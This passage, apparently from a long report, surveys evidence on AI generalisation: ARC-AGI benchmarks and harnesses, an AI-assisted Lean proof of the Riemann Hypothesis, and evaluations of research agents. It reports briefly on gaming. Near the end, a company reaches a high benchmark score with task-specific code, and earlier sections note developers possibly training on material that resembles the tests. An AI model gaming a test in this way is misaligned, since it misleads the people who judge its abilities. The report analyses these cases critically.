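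OpenAI's case is convincing if the question is whether the system can learn unfamiliar games. The people in the study could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and neither setting gives a model any information about how a game works. A harness can help much more than that. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few public games before launch. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another public game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had probably solved part of the problem themselves when they built the harness.

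ARC Prize favors a common harness because it makes models easier to compare. If every developer uses its own memory software, a higher score may just reflect better software, and ARC Prize cannot read the private reasoning that the adapter preserves. The Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to decide what to write down. Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness, a difference that is not visible in the near-perfect adapter scores.

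The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chollet distinguished general settings from help designed for a particular test, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as accepting different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". In September, ARC Prize promised to report both scores.

### How specialised systems learned to solve the grids

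Entrants in the annual competition build systems specifically for ARC and run them on limited hardware. The 2020 winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a search that combined simple hand-written operations into programs and tested each program on the example pairs. For the invented puzzle above, a successful program might find the shapes, count their cells, pick the largest and erase the rest. The search soon needs a lot of computation, because 100 operations allow 100 million different four-step programs.

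Scores on the ARC tests rose in 2024 largely because of test-time training, in which a system trains a network on each puzzle before answering it. A puzzle may have only three example pairs, but a program can rotate, reflect and recolour them to produce many more, because a rule such as "keep the largest shape" still applies after these changes. This training changes the network's weights slightly for each puzzle, whereas in-context learning leaves them unchanged. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's competition.

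OpenAI's early reasoning model o3 did so well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 that ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) told readers to update "all intuition about AI capabilities". Models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly on the test in March 2026, so model size alone had not been enough for a high score.

The main idea of 2025 was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and uses the errors to improve the next attempt. ARC suits this method because the system can check each attempt against the example pairs. If a model writes a program that keeps the tallest shape, the program will give the wrong output for the third pair, and the model can use that error to revise it. A program that passes may still be wrong on the new grid, but most wrong programs fail on the examples. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's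 fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), the start-up Poetiq used such a loop with GPT-5.2 to reach 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for under $8 per puzzle.

A network can also refine its answer internally. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's 2025 best paper award, has about seven million weights. It keeps a draft answer and working notes, and passes both through the same small network repeatedly. CompressARC, another winner that year, trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It searches for a short description of that puzzle, based on the theory that simple rules generalise better.

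Small networks have since improved a lot. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Its training data included the examples from the test puzzles but not the puzzles' answers. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports a higher score from a network designed around the two-dimensional layout of the grids.

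| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20–34% | 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's transformer | 76% | 17% |

Vakde and Cognizant report scores on public puzzles, which developers can use to tune their systems. Even so, these networks can't hold a conversation or add up a shopping bill, so solving most of ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require broad intelligence. Their scores drop steeply on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests they are much better at finding one rule than at combining several.

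Specialised systems did far better on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition, whose results ARC Prize announced on 4 December. Faisal reported that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%. Four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, which nobody had won before. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs came first with 72.56% and Chen was second, but the $700,000 grand prize for that test remains unclaimed. A team led by Alexis Fox won the paper prize for another method centred on memory, which lets a model search a complete record of what it has seen and done.

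*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that is unusual because it uses no neural network. It evolves many candidate rules and favours those that describe the grids most briefly. Hand-written detectors for shapes and other core knowledge guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Its score is well below those of the leading models, but people can read every step of its reasoning. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

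Case and Danger's result shows that a program can solve a modest part of the test by searching and preferring short rules, without a large body of training data. Much of that success is due to the people who decided which shapes and patterns the program should look for. Case and Danger do not want the field to abandon neural networks, and their result doesn't suggest that it should.

### Training for the test

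Developers can prepare models for the ARC format even when the answers are secret. The launch paper gives an example from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC stores each colour as a number, and the test prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model still wrote the correct pairings "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, so it had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training.

Knowing the colour code wouldn't reveal the hidden answers. Training on similar puzzles is a bigger concern. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, a hidden one may closely resemble something the model has practised. Chollet and his colleagues believe this happened with the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, perhaps unintentionally. High scores on those versions are therefore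 poor evidence about how models handle an unfamiliar kind of problem, though they still show skill at combining familiar rules.

The same could have happened with ARC-AGI-3 between March and September, since developers could have produced large numbers of imitation games. The hidden games work differently from the public ones, which limits how much this would help, but Tufa Labs' result suggests it would still help quite a bit. The company won a preview competition in 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games, using a network that learned which actions changed the screen. After a year of work aimed at this test, it scored 72.56%, though the games and scoring were not identical.

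OpenAI points to a success outside ARC, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The timing helps to rule out memorised moves, but the first Slay the Spire has been popular for years, so the kind of game was not new.

A model that had practised on thousands of games imitating the test would still have to discover the rules and goal of each hidden test game as it played. Astra did this with fewer actions than most successful human players. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only match stored patterns, unless "pattern" includes a general method for exploring games. It doesn't show how well the method would work outside small grids with fixed rules.

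Cost is a weaker objection. Astra's best run cost about $340 per semi-private game, compared with roughly $13 to $18 for a human participant. ARC Prize calculates that the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The difference matters if intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills, as Chollet argues, because the score counts actions but not computation. But prices have been falling fast. OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per grid puzzle in late 2024 and GPT-5.2 about $12 a year later, although much of the saving came from running fewer attempts in parallel.

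### From solving to inventing

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. It had warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because every game has a small world, fixed rules and a definite way to win, while much of real life has none of these.

In the launch paper, Chollet and his colleagues also argued that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject, while human reasoning does not. But the tumour experiments showed that human reasoning depends on it too. Models may well depend on familiarity more than people do, but we can't tell from the ARC scores without a record of what each model practised.

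The next version, ARC-AGI-4, should come out in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it targets what the organisers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. In the earlier versions, a solver could succeed by combining familiar ideas about objects, movement and goals in an unfamiliar way. A test of invention would have to require a method the solver doesn't already have. Its designers would also need a way to recognise good solutions they hadn't thought of, which is much harder than checking the colours in a grid.

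## Open problems in mathematics

The designers of ARC-AGI-4 want problems that require an idea the solver doesn't already have. Mathematics has many such problems. Mathematicians keep lists of questions that nobody has answered, so a model can't solve them by copying a known answer. In 2026, AI systems began to answer hundreds of these questions, and in November one system helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous of them.

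An open problem may be less unfamiliar to a model than it seems. A solution may already exist in an obscure paper, a user may include unpublished work in a prompt, and most of the tools needed for a solution have usually been published. The combination of steps is almost certainly new, but only experts who have studied the proof can judge whether the method is new. Old problems are better tests than freshly generated puzzles in one respect, because many able people have already tried the obvious combinations and failed.

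### What a proof in Lean establishes

Many of the new proofs are too long for anyone to read, so mathematicians rely on Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, tests every step against a few logical axioms, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others.

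Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a file defined "prime" to mean "odd", the proof would be easy (4 is 1 + 3, 6 is 1 + 5 and so on), and Lean would accept it. Somebody therefore has to check the definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

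A valid proof also does not show whether its ideas are new, how many failed attempts came before it, or how much help the model had. These questions matter more than whether the theorem is true when judging whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected the prime numbers to the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

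Here s is a complex number, and the function has a standard extension to values of s where the sum has no finite total. Its zeros at the negative even integers are well understood, but it also has infinitely many others. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of 1/2.

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how far the number of primes differs from a smooth estimate. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the usual estimate gives 78,628. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at that point can't be more than about 550, and this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number chosen. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis is true.

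AI systems had made progress on related questions earlier in the year. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had built on decades of research to raise the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie.

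Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. The proof also covers a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that mathematicians often use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a much broader family of functions.

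A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The statement applied four criteria from a blog post published earlier that month:

1. **The statement is correct.** It is the version in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined.
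2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people built it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers wrote a separate file containing Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. This rules out tricks like redefining "prime".
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

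The first criterion is especially reassuring because Loeffler and Stoll published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit their argument. Maier noted that a few of the longest checks were still running on 22 November, but none had rejected the proof. Several independently written checkers would now all have to miss an error, which is less likely than the referees of an ordinary long paper missing one.

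### Who supplied what

Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where the task is to count points on a curve. His method uses a polynomial that vanishes several times at each of those points. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times at each point, there can be at most 100 points. The method didn't carry over to whole numbers because they have no obvious counterpart to vanishing ten times at a point.

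thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's note at length. Alpöge wrote that he had set the two of them to combining two quite different ideas from a toy setting, a simplified version of the problem. He then guided the work to a comparable situation for the real one. The ideas in the toy setting led them to examine chains of theta lifts, which are operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. Each link in the chain would imitate one of the repeated zeros in Stepanov's argument.

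Claude proposed that the chain have about √X links for a sum over the primes up to X, or about 1,000 links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge chose this as one example from tens of such contributions, and he expected it to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

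Other people and machines also contributed. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a result from OpenAI, the "Stepanov determinant", and ends on 16 November. The proof builds on Mathlib and on theories that number theorists had spent decades developing.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much steering Claude needed. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or his computing budget. He also works for the company that sells Claude, and he announced the proof a day after the company's stock-market debut. Although the Lean checks don't depend on his word, readers have to rely on it to divide the credit between him and Claude. Still, he is unusually frank about what he doesn't understand, and a number theorist has no obvious reason to understate his own part in the biggest result of his life.

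In the tumour experiments, most students could use the general's story once somebody hinted that it might help. Alpöge also gave Claude a hint, but it was one that very few people could have given. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in a New York Times article excerpted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The result is therefore poor evidence that Claude would have proved the hypothesis if a stranger had asked it to. But a hint about where to look is far from a proof, and Claude apparently supplied many of the steps that Alpöge could not.

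### From 17 million lines to six pages

Alpöge wrote in his note that a version in ordinary prose had run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said the figure was a joke, though he acknowledged that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting everything that the final theorems didn't use. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, this would have removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument took up 6.6% of the proof. The rest built the tools it needed, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Much of the proof's length therefore comes from gaps in Lean's library and has little to do with the depth of the new argument.

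On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant for reading, while the other has about 76,000. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and the people mostly gave directions and advice. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across all of it, and then packed it up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The compact version compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer, while the original takes 21 hours on a powerful server.

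Human explanations followed quickly. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo set out the argument in 15 steps with help from several AI systems. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note on its central logic, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says distils the earlier work by Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein. Two other groups have produced accounts of more than 1,000 pages each. AI wrote much of them, and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that no independent person has reviewed them in full.

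The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication in a suitable journal, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The delay is due more to uncertainty about credit and procedure than to doubt about the theorem.

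### Whether the ideas are new

In an interview in March, before any of this happened, Terence Tao of UCLA explained that mathematicians prize problems like this one because they expect the solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. His explanation, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, is a useful standard for judging what happened. In October, he guessed that a proof might come around 2050.

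OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof seems to have combined known ideas in a new way. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that it used many things "that people had toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. The paper had 49 pages, but a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that he could summarise the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

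Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Keating's first impression of the full proof was that its ideas were "completely different". He called it several orders of magnitude more shocking than the earlier result, which he had never expected to see in his lifetime. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP he didn't think any human had been about to find the proof. Conrey had seen only Alpöge's four-page note at the time.

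Rubinstein's later account makes the proof look less strange. The proof connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, which number theorists have studied for well over a century. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ is either zero or at least 1,024 in size, so if other reasoning shows it is smaller than that, it must be zero. Proofs in other parts of number theory have long used this conflict between divisibility and size.

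The proof therefore seems to meet the second half of Tao's standard, a new connection between separate areas. Specialists will have to judge whether the √X chain also counts as a new type of mathematics, and by early December they had worked with the argument for only a few weeks. Either way, the argument goes far beyond the combinations in the controlled experiments, where small models failed to apply two familiar operations in an untried order. A leading expert is struggling to recognise the ideas, which also makes it hard to maintain that models cannot invent anything.

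Claude probably did not get the proof from someone else's draft. The only known rival is a manuscript of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, who had shared it with colleagues months earlier. Masullo avoided using AI, partly because he didn't trust it with his ideas. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, said the two approaches are completely different. Conrad also called it outrageous that Alpöge released a proof he did not fully understand.

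According to TechSpot, James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem behind Claude's August result had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. A chatbot user's success in April is a more modest example. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026) quotes Tao as saying that the method, which came from ChatGPT, had revealed a new way to think about large numbers, though its long-term significance was unclear.

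### OpenAI's claims

OpenAI has announced more results than Anthropic, but most have had less scrutiny than the Riemann proof. Its first Millennium Prize claim, in September, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI said its agents had shown that it can in a forced version of the problem, where an outside force acts on the fluid.

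On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on similar breakdowns in other fluid equations, and a dispute over credit followed. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American (2026) that the company had not used their prompts or proofs. The magazine noted that it is hard to trace where an AI system's mathematical ideas come from. Their source can remain uncertain even when the proof is correct, and the same uncertainty affects any problem on which other people have unpublished work.

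On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by one unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. The number of results is unclear, since Understanding AI counts 706 and Superinteressante 377.

OpenAI released three more claims in late October, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The first would overturn the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists proposed in 1999 and have used in hundreds of papers. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every possibility for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, the steps needed by any method grow exponentially, with at least some fixed fraction of n in the exponent.

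OpenAI says its model found a faster method. If a method took 2 to the power of √n steps for a problem with n variables, it would need 1,024 steps for 100 variables instead of about 10³⁰. OpenAI's method may still be far too slow to use, and it doesn't settle whether P equals NP.

The second claim is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves behave when averaged over time. OpenAI says the result implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had solved its three-dimensional case in 2025. The third claim is that certain four-dimensional quantum field theories, including the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exist as consistent mathematical objects.

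The table shows how far each claim had been checked as of the latest reports, which date from October for the last three claims and from November or December for Navier–Stokes.

| OpenAI's claim | What is public | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Navier–Stokes | A proof | Appears correct, but mathematicians have not fully vetted it |
| October manuscripts | 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs | Varies, with possible errors where there is no Lean proof |
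| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | A proof and a Lean version | A group of experts is examining it and has not certified it |
| Local smoothing | A proof | Open to anyone, with no appointed group |
| Quantum field theories | Only part of the material | A group of physicists is studying it and writing its own account |

UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report, says that people have not yet verified the Navier–Stokes solution with the same confidence as the Riemann proof. Alpöge and Buckmaster have since claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with nothing pushing it. Their 79-page paper came out on the same day as the Riemann proof and depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* was published.

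The day before OpenAI's three announcements, AGMAI, a panel of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, advised against part of the procedure. OpenAI's approach to mathematicians led to the panel's creation, but the panel works independently. It objects to companies choosing in advance which mathematicians will receive a result and present it to everyone else, because this gives a few people early access, lets the company use their reputations and encourages it to pick sympathetic experts. AGMAI wants companies to use scientific repositories that they don't control, provide formal proofs and disclose how they selected the problems.

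OpenAI acknowledged that its approach might have problems. The group examining the Exponential Time Hypothesis includes two of the people who proposed it, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, along with Ryan Williams of MIT. They stressed that their participation does not certify the result. Williams said they had signed no confidentiality agreement and would receive no pay. Those terms address some of the worry about independence, and anyone can inspect the proof. The objection about unequal access is stronger for the physics result, because other physicists haven't seen the material and so can't check it.

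### The missing denominator

AGMAI's request for information about problem selection matters for judging ability as well as for fairness. A success rate can't be calculated from a list of solved problems without knowing how many were attempted. Suppose each of the 722 manuscripts contains the solution to one problem. OpenAI's model could have produced the same list by trying 1,000 problems and solving about 72% of them, or by trying 100,000 and solving about 0.7%.

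The Riemann proof is less exposed to this objection than most. thezvi points out that AI companies could earlier have been solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for AI, whereas people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as a milestone. That is a good reply to the worry that the target was chosen afterwards, but it doesn't show how many other famous problems the same effort failed to solve, or how many attempts at this one failed.

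Fixed sets of problems make it possible to measure a success rate. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains research-level problems whose writers already know the answers. When it came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. The problems are very hard, but each has a solution that an expert could find.

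The results were very different on a set of 68 problems from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 2.9%, when Epoch gave it a fixed budget. If those 68 were a random sample of similar problems, the model's true success rate could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 10%.

The gap between these scores doesn't prove that the model was merely recalling methods on FrontierMath. People have already failed to solve the open problems, and some may be false as stated or need very long proofs. Solving two would be impressive for a human mathematician working through the same list. But the low success rate tempers the headlines, because a system can produce hundreds of new theorems and still fail on the great majority of open questions it tries. A larger budget or a stronger model might do better, and results from a fixed budget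 are weak evidence of what OpenAI's unreleased model could do.

### Transfer or search

Some people will take these proofs as evidence that models can transfer what they have learned to new problems, as a person does. Others will attribute them to a vast search in a field unusually well suited to it. Mathematics has an enormous literature for models to learn from, and software can check large numbers of attempted proofs, so a company can keep generating attempts until one passes.

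The second account has strong support. Even a model that rarely produces a correct proof will probably find one if it makes enough attempts. A computer can check a million wrong proofs to find the right one, which no mathematician would do. OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of computing in its September effort. In Claude's work on the zeros in August, all 650 ideas from the first round failed before a later round succeeded.

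However, a checker like Lean can only reject false steps, and can't show which of the endless valid steps lead towards the theorem. If a proof needed only 100 steps, with ten reasonable choices at each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ routes to try. The August project used about 31 million tokens, enough to try only a tiny fraction of them. The model must therefore have been good at picking promising ideas on a problem nobody had solved, and learning to do that from old problems is a form of transfer.

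The √X chain is harder still to explain as brute search. According to Alpöge, Claude suggested the length because of what each link was supposed to imitate, and the proof came afterwards. The method also extended from the zeta function to Dirichlet L-functions. Axiom Math, an AI company, says it has extended the method again to the zeta functions of certain number fields, though nobody has fully confirmed this. A proof that had passed the checker by luck would be less likely to extend to other functions.

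The huge literature probably helped in a different way. Alpöge's note lists ingredients from across number theory, and few people know all those areas well. Students in the tumour experiments often failed to notice that a story they remembered was relevant. A model trained on most of the mathematical literature can test thousands of possible connections, which gives it an advantage in finding the relevant ones. This fits Keating's remark about the quasi-Riemann proof, since the pieces were available but nobody had put them together.

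The evidence favours transfer, and search is a large part of how the models achieve it. Human mathematicians also try many ideas and discard nearly all of them. The strongest remaining objection from supporters of the search account is about efficiency. A person who proved a major theorem would have made perhaps a few thousand serious attempts in a lifetime, but nobody can say how many a model needs until companies publish their failures and budgets. These results also don't establish that models would have the same ability in fields without a checker, where they can't be trained or corrected as easily. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will still struggle to plan a wedding even when they can solve the hardest problems in mathematics.

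## Scientific research and everyday work

Success in mathematics and games may not carry over to research and office work, because most of that work has no quick or automatic check. Lean can reject a bad proof automatically, and a player of an ARC game finds out at once whether a level is complete. But a scientist may not learn for months whether an idea was good, and a manager's request rarely states everything the manager wants.

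Laboratory tests can sometimes be used to check a model's work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, with little human help after the first prompt. More than 20% of the designs from two of its models worked, though the rate ranged from 90% on one target to zero on another. These are the company's own figures, and most of the targets were standard and well studied. The goal was also unusually clear, since a test can show whether a protein binds.

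### Research questions without published answers

An agent is a model in a harness that lets it work through a long task with little supervision. Most tests of whether agents can do AI research give them a number to improve, such as the speed of a training run. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that was accepted.

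Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a third method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and access to graphics cards and the open web. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. For each original paper, one of its authors then graded the agent's version.

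Both rejected what they read. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the other got a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. A person had to step in for only one technical fault, a bug in the harness. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who answered the question in advance had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' opening ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the human researchers had started with.

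The agents struggled when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on tables considered six approaches, tested them on data with artificial changes, and dropped them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called the step from a few failures to that conclusion "a huge leap". The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

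Claude's August work on the zeta function shows that models can keep going after many failures. But unlike a mathematical argument that fails a check, an idea that fails on a small artificial dataset may still be right. The agent has to judge whether the test was good enough to reject the idea, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents judged this badly.

AI reviewers also read the agents' drafts repeatedly, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, such as hand-picked data. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never started again. Most students in the tumour experiments could use a plain hint, so the agents' failure to use these warnings seems to count against them. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because telling someone that their data are weak reveals much less than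 telling them that a story contains the solution.

Some failures were more mundane. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which the agents knew about. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another bad review. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to make their papers look better.

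Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclosed this. Still, none of this seems likely to have led graders to give a good paper 1 out of 6. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness reproduced most of the failures, though that agent did find real data to work with and used its whole budget in just over two days.

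A bigger gap is that nobody asked another human researcher to answer the same question in six days. The original researchers had months and far more computing time. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they couldn't report that they had made no progress. The result is good evidence that agents from mid-2026 could not replace the people who wrote these two papers, but weaker evidence about how the agents compare with a capable newcomer to the topic.

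Newer models may have better judgement. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, scored highest on TasteVal, a test of "research taste", but thezvi reports that the writer Gwern found serious problems with the test and that some answers may have leaked. Repeating the shadow evaluations would be a more convincing check, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to do this with stronger models.

### Taking the instructions away

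*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model depends on guidance by giving it the same problem several times, with less help each time. It includes 60 research tasks from 11 fields, including physics, medicine and robotics.

In one task, the agent receives snapshots of a pattern that changes over time and has to predict what it will look like later. There are four versions of the prompt:

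1. The first gives the equation that governs the pattern and the formulas for solving it step by step.
2. The second describes the main ingredients of the equation and names some suitable ways to solve it.
3. The third gives only the goal and the data.
4. The fourth adds distractions to the third, including wrong guesses about the equation and chatter about sport and the market for computer chips.

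The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness. The table shows the average scores out of 100, along with three of the combinations.

| System | Full procedure | Method only | Goal and data | With distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 50.9 | 29.1 | 26.6 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest effort | 71.8 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.3 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 42.4 |
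| MiMo V2.5 Pro in its own harness | 27.7 | 11.3 | 11.5 | 14.1 |

Removing the detailed procedure lowered the average score by 21.8 points (the first two columns), while removing the method as well lowered it by only another 2.5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that systems struggle to turn a method into a complete working procedure, and that choosing the method is not the main bottleneck. The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol, fits this conclusion especially well. It scored slightly higher without the method than with it, though the difference was well within the normal variation between runs.

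The scores measure independence less directly than they seem to. In the pattern task, the full procedure includes the equation, and finding a suitable one is a large part of the problem in the third version, so anyone would do worse without it. With only the goal and the data, the average system kept 52% of its score and GPT-5.6 Sol kept 72%. There are no human scores, so we don't know whether a good physicist would keep more or less. Even with the full procedure, the average system got only about half marks, so a large part of what the test measures is the ability to carry out a long piece of technical work.

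The tasks also have clear goals and reference answers, even in the hardest version. An agent has to work out how to reach the result, but somebody has already decided which result counts. The persona and table questions left that decision to the agents, which may be why they did so much worse on them than their engineering ability would suggest. The tasks also came from existing scientific sources, so the test doesn't show that the methods were new to the models.

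High scores on this test will probably become harder to interpret. In November, the Swedish company Unizen AI announced a score of 79.86, well above every system in the table. The company measured the score itself, and nobody else has confirmed it. It used the public version of the test, for which the reference answers are available. Its software solved each task with code built for that task in advance, and didn't read the prompts. Software like this could score very well without being able to handle a task outside the test's 60.

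### An enzyme that somebody had already found

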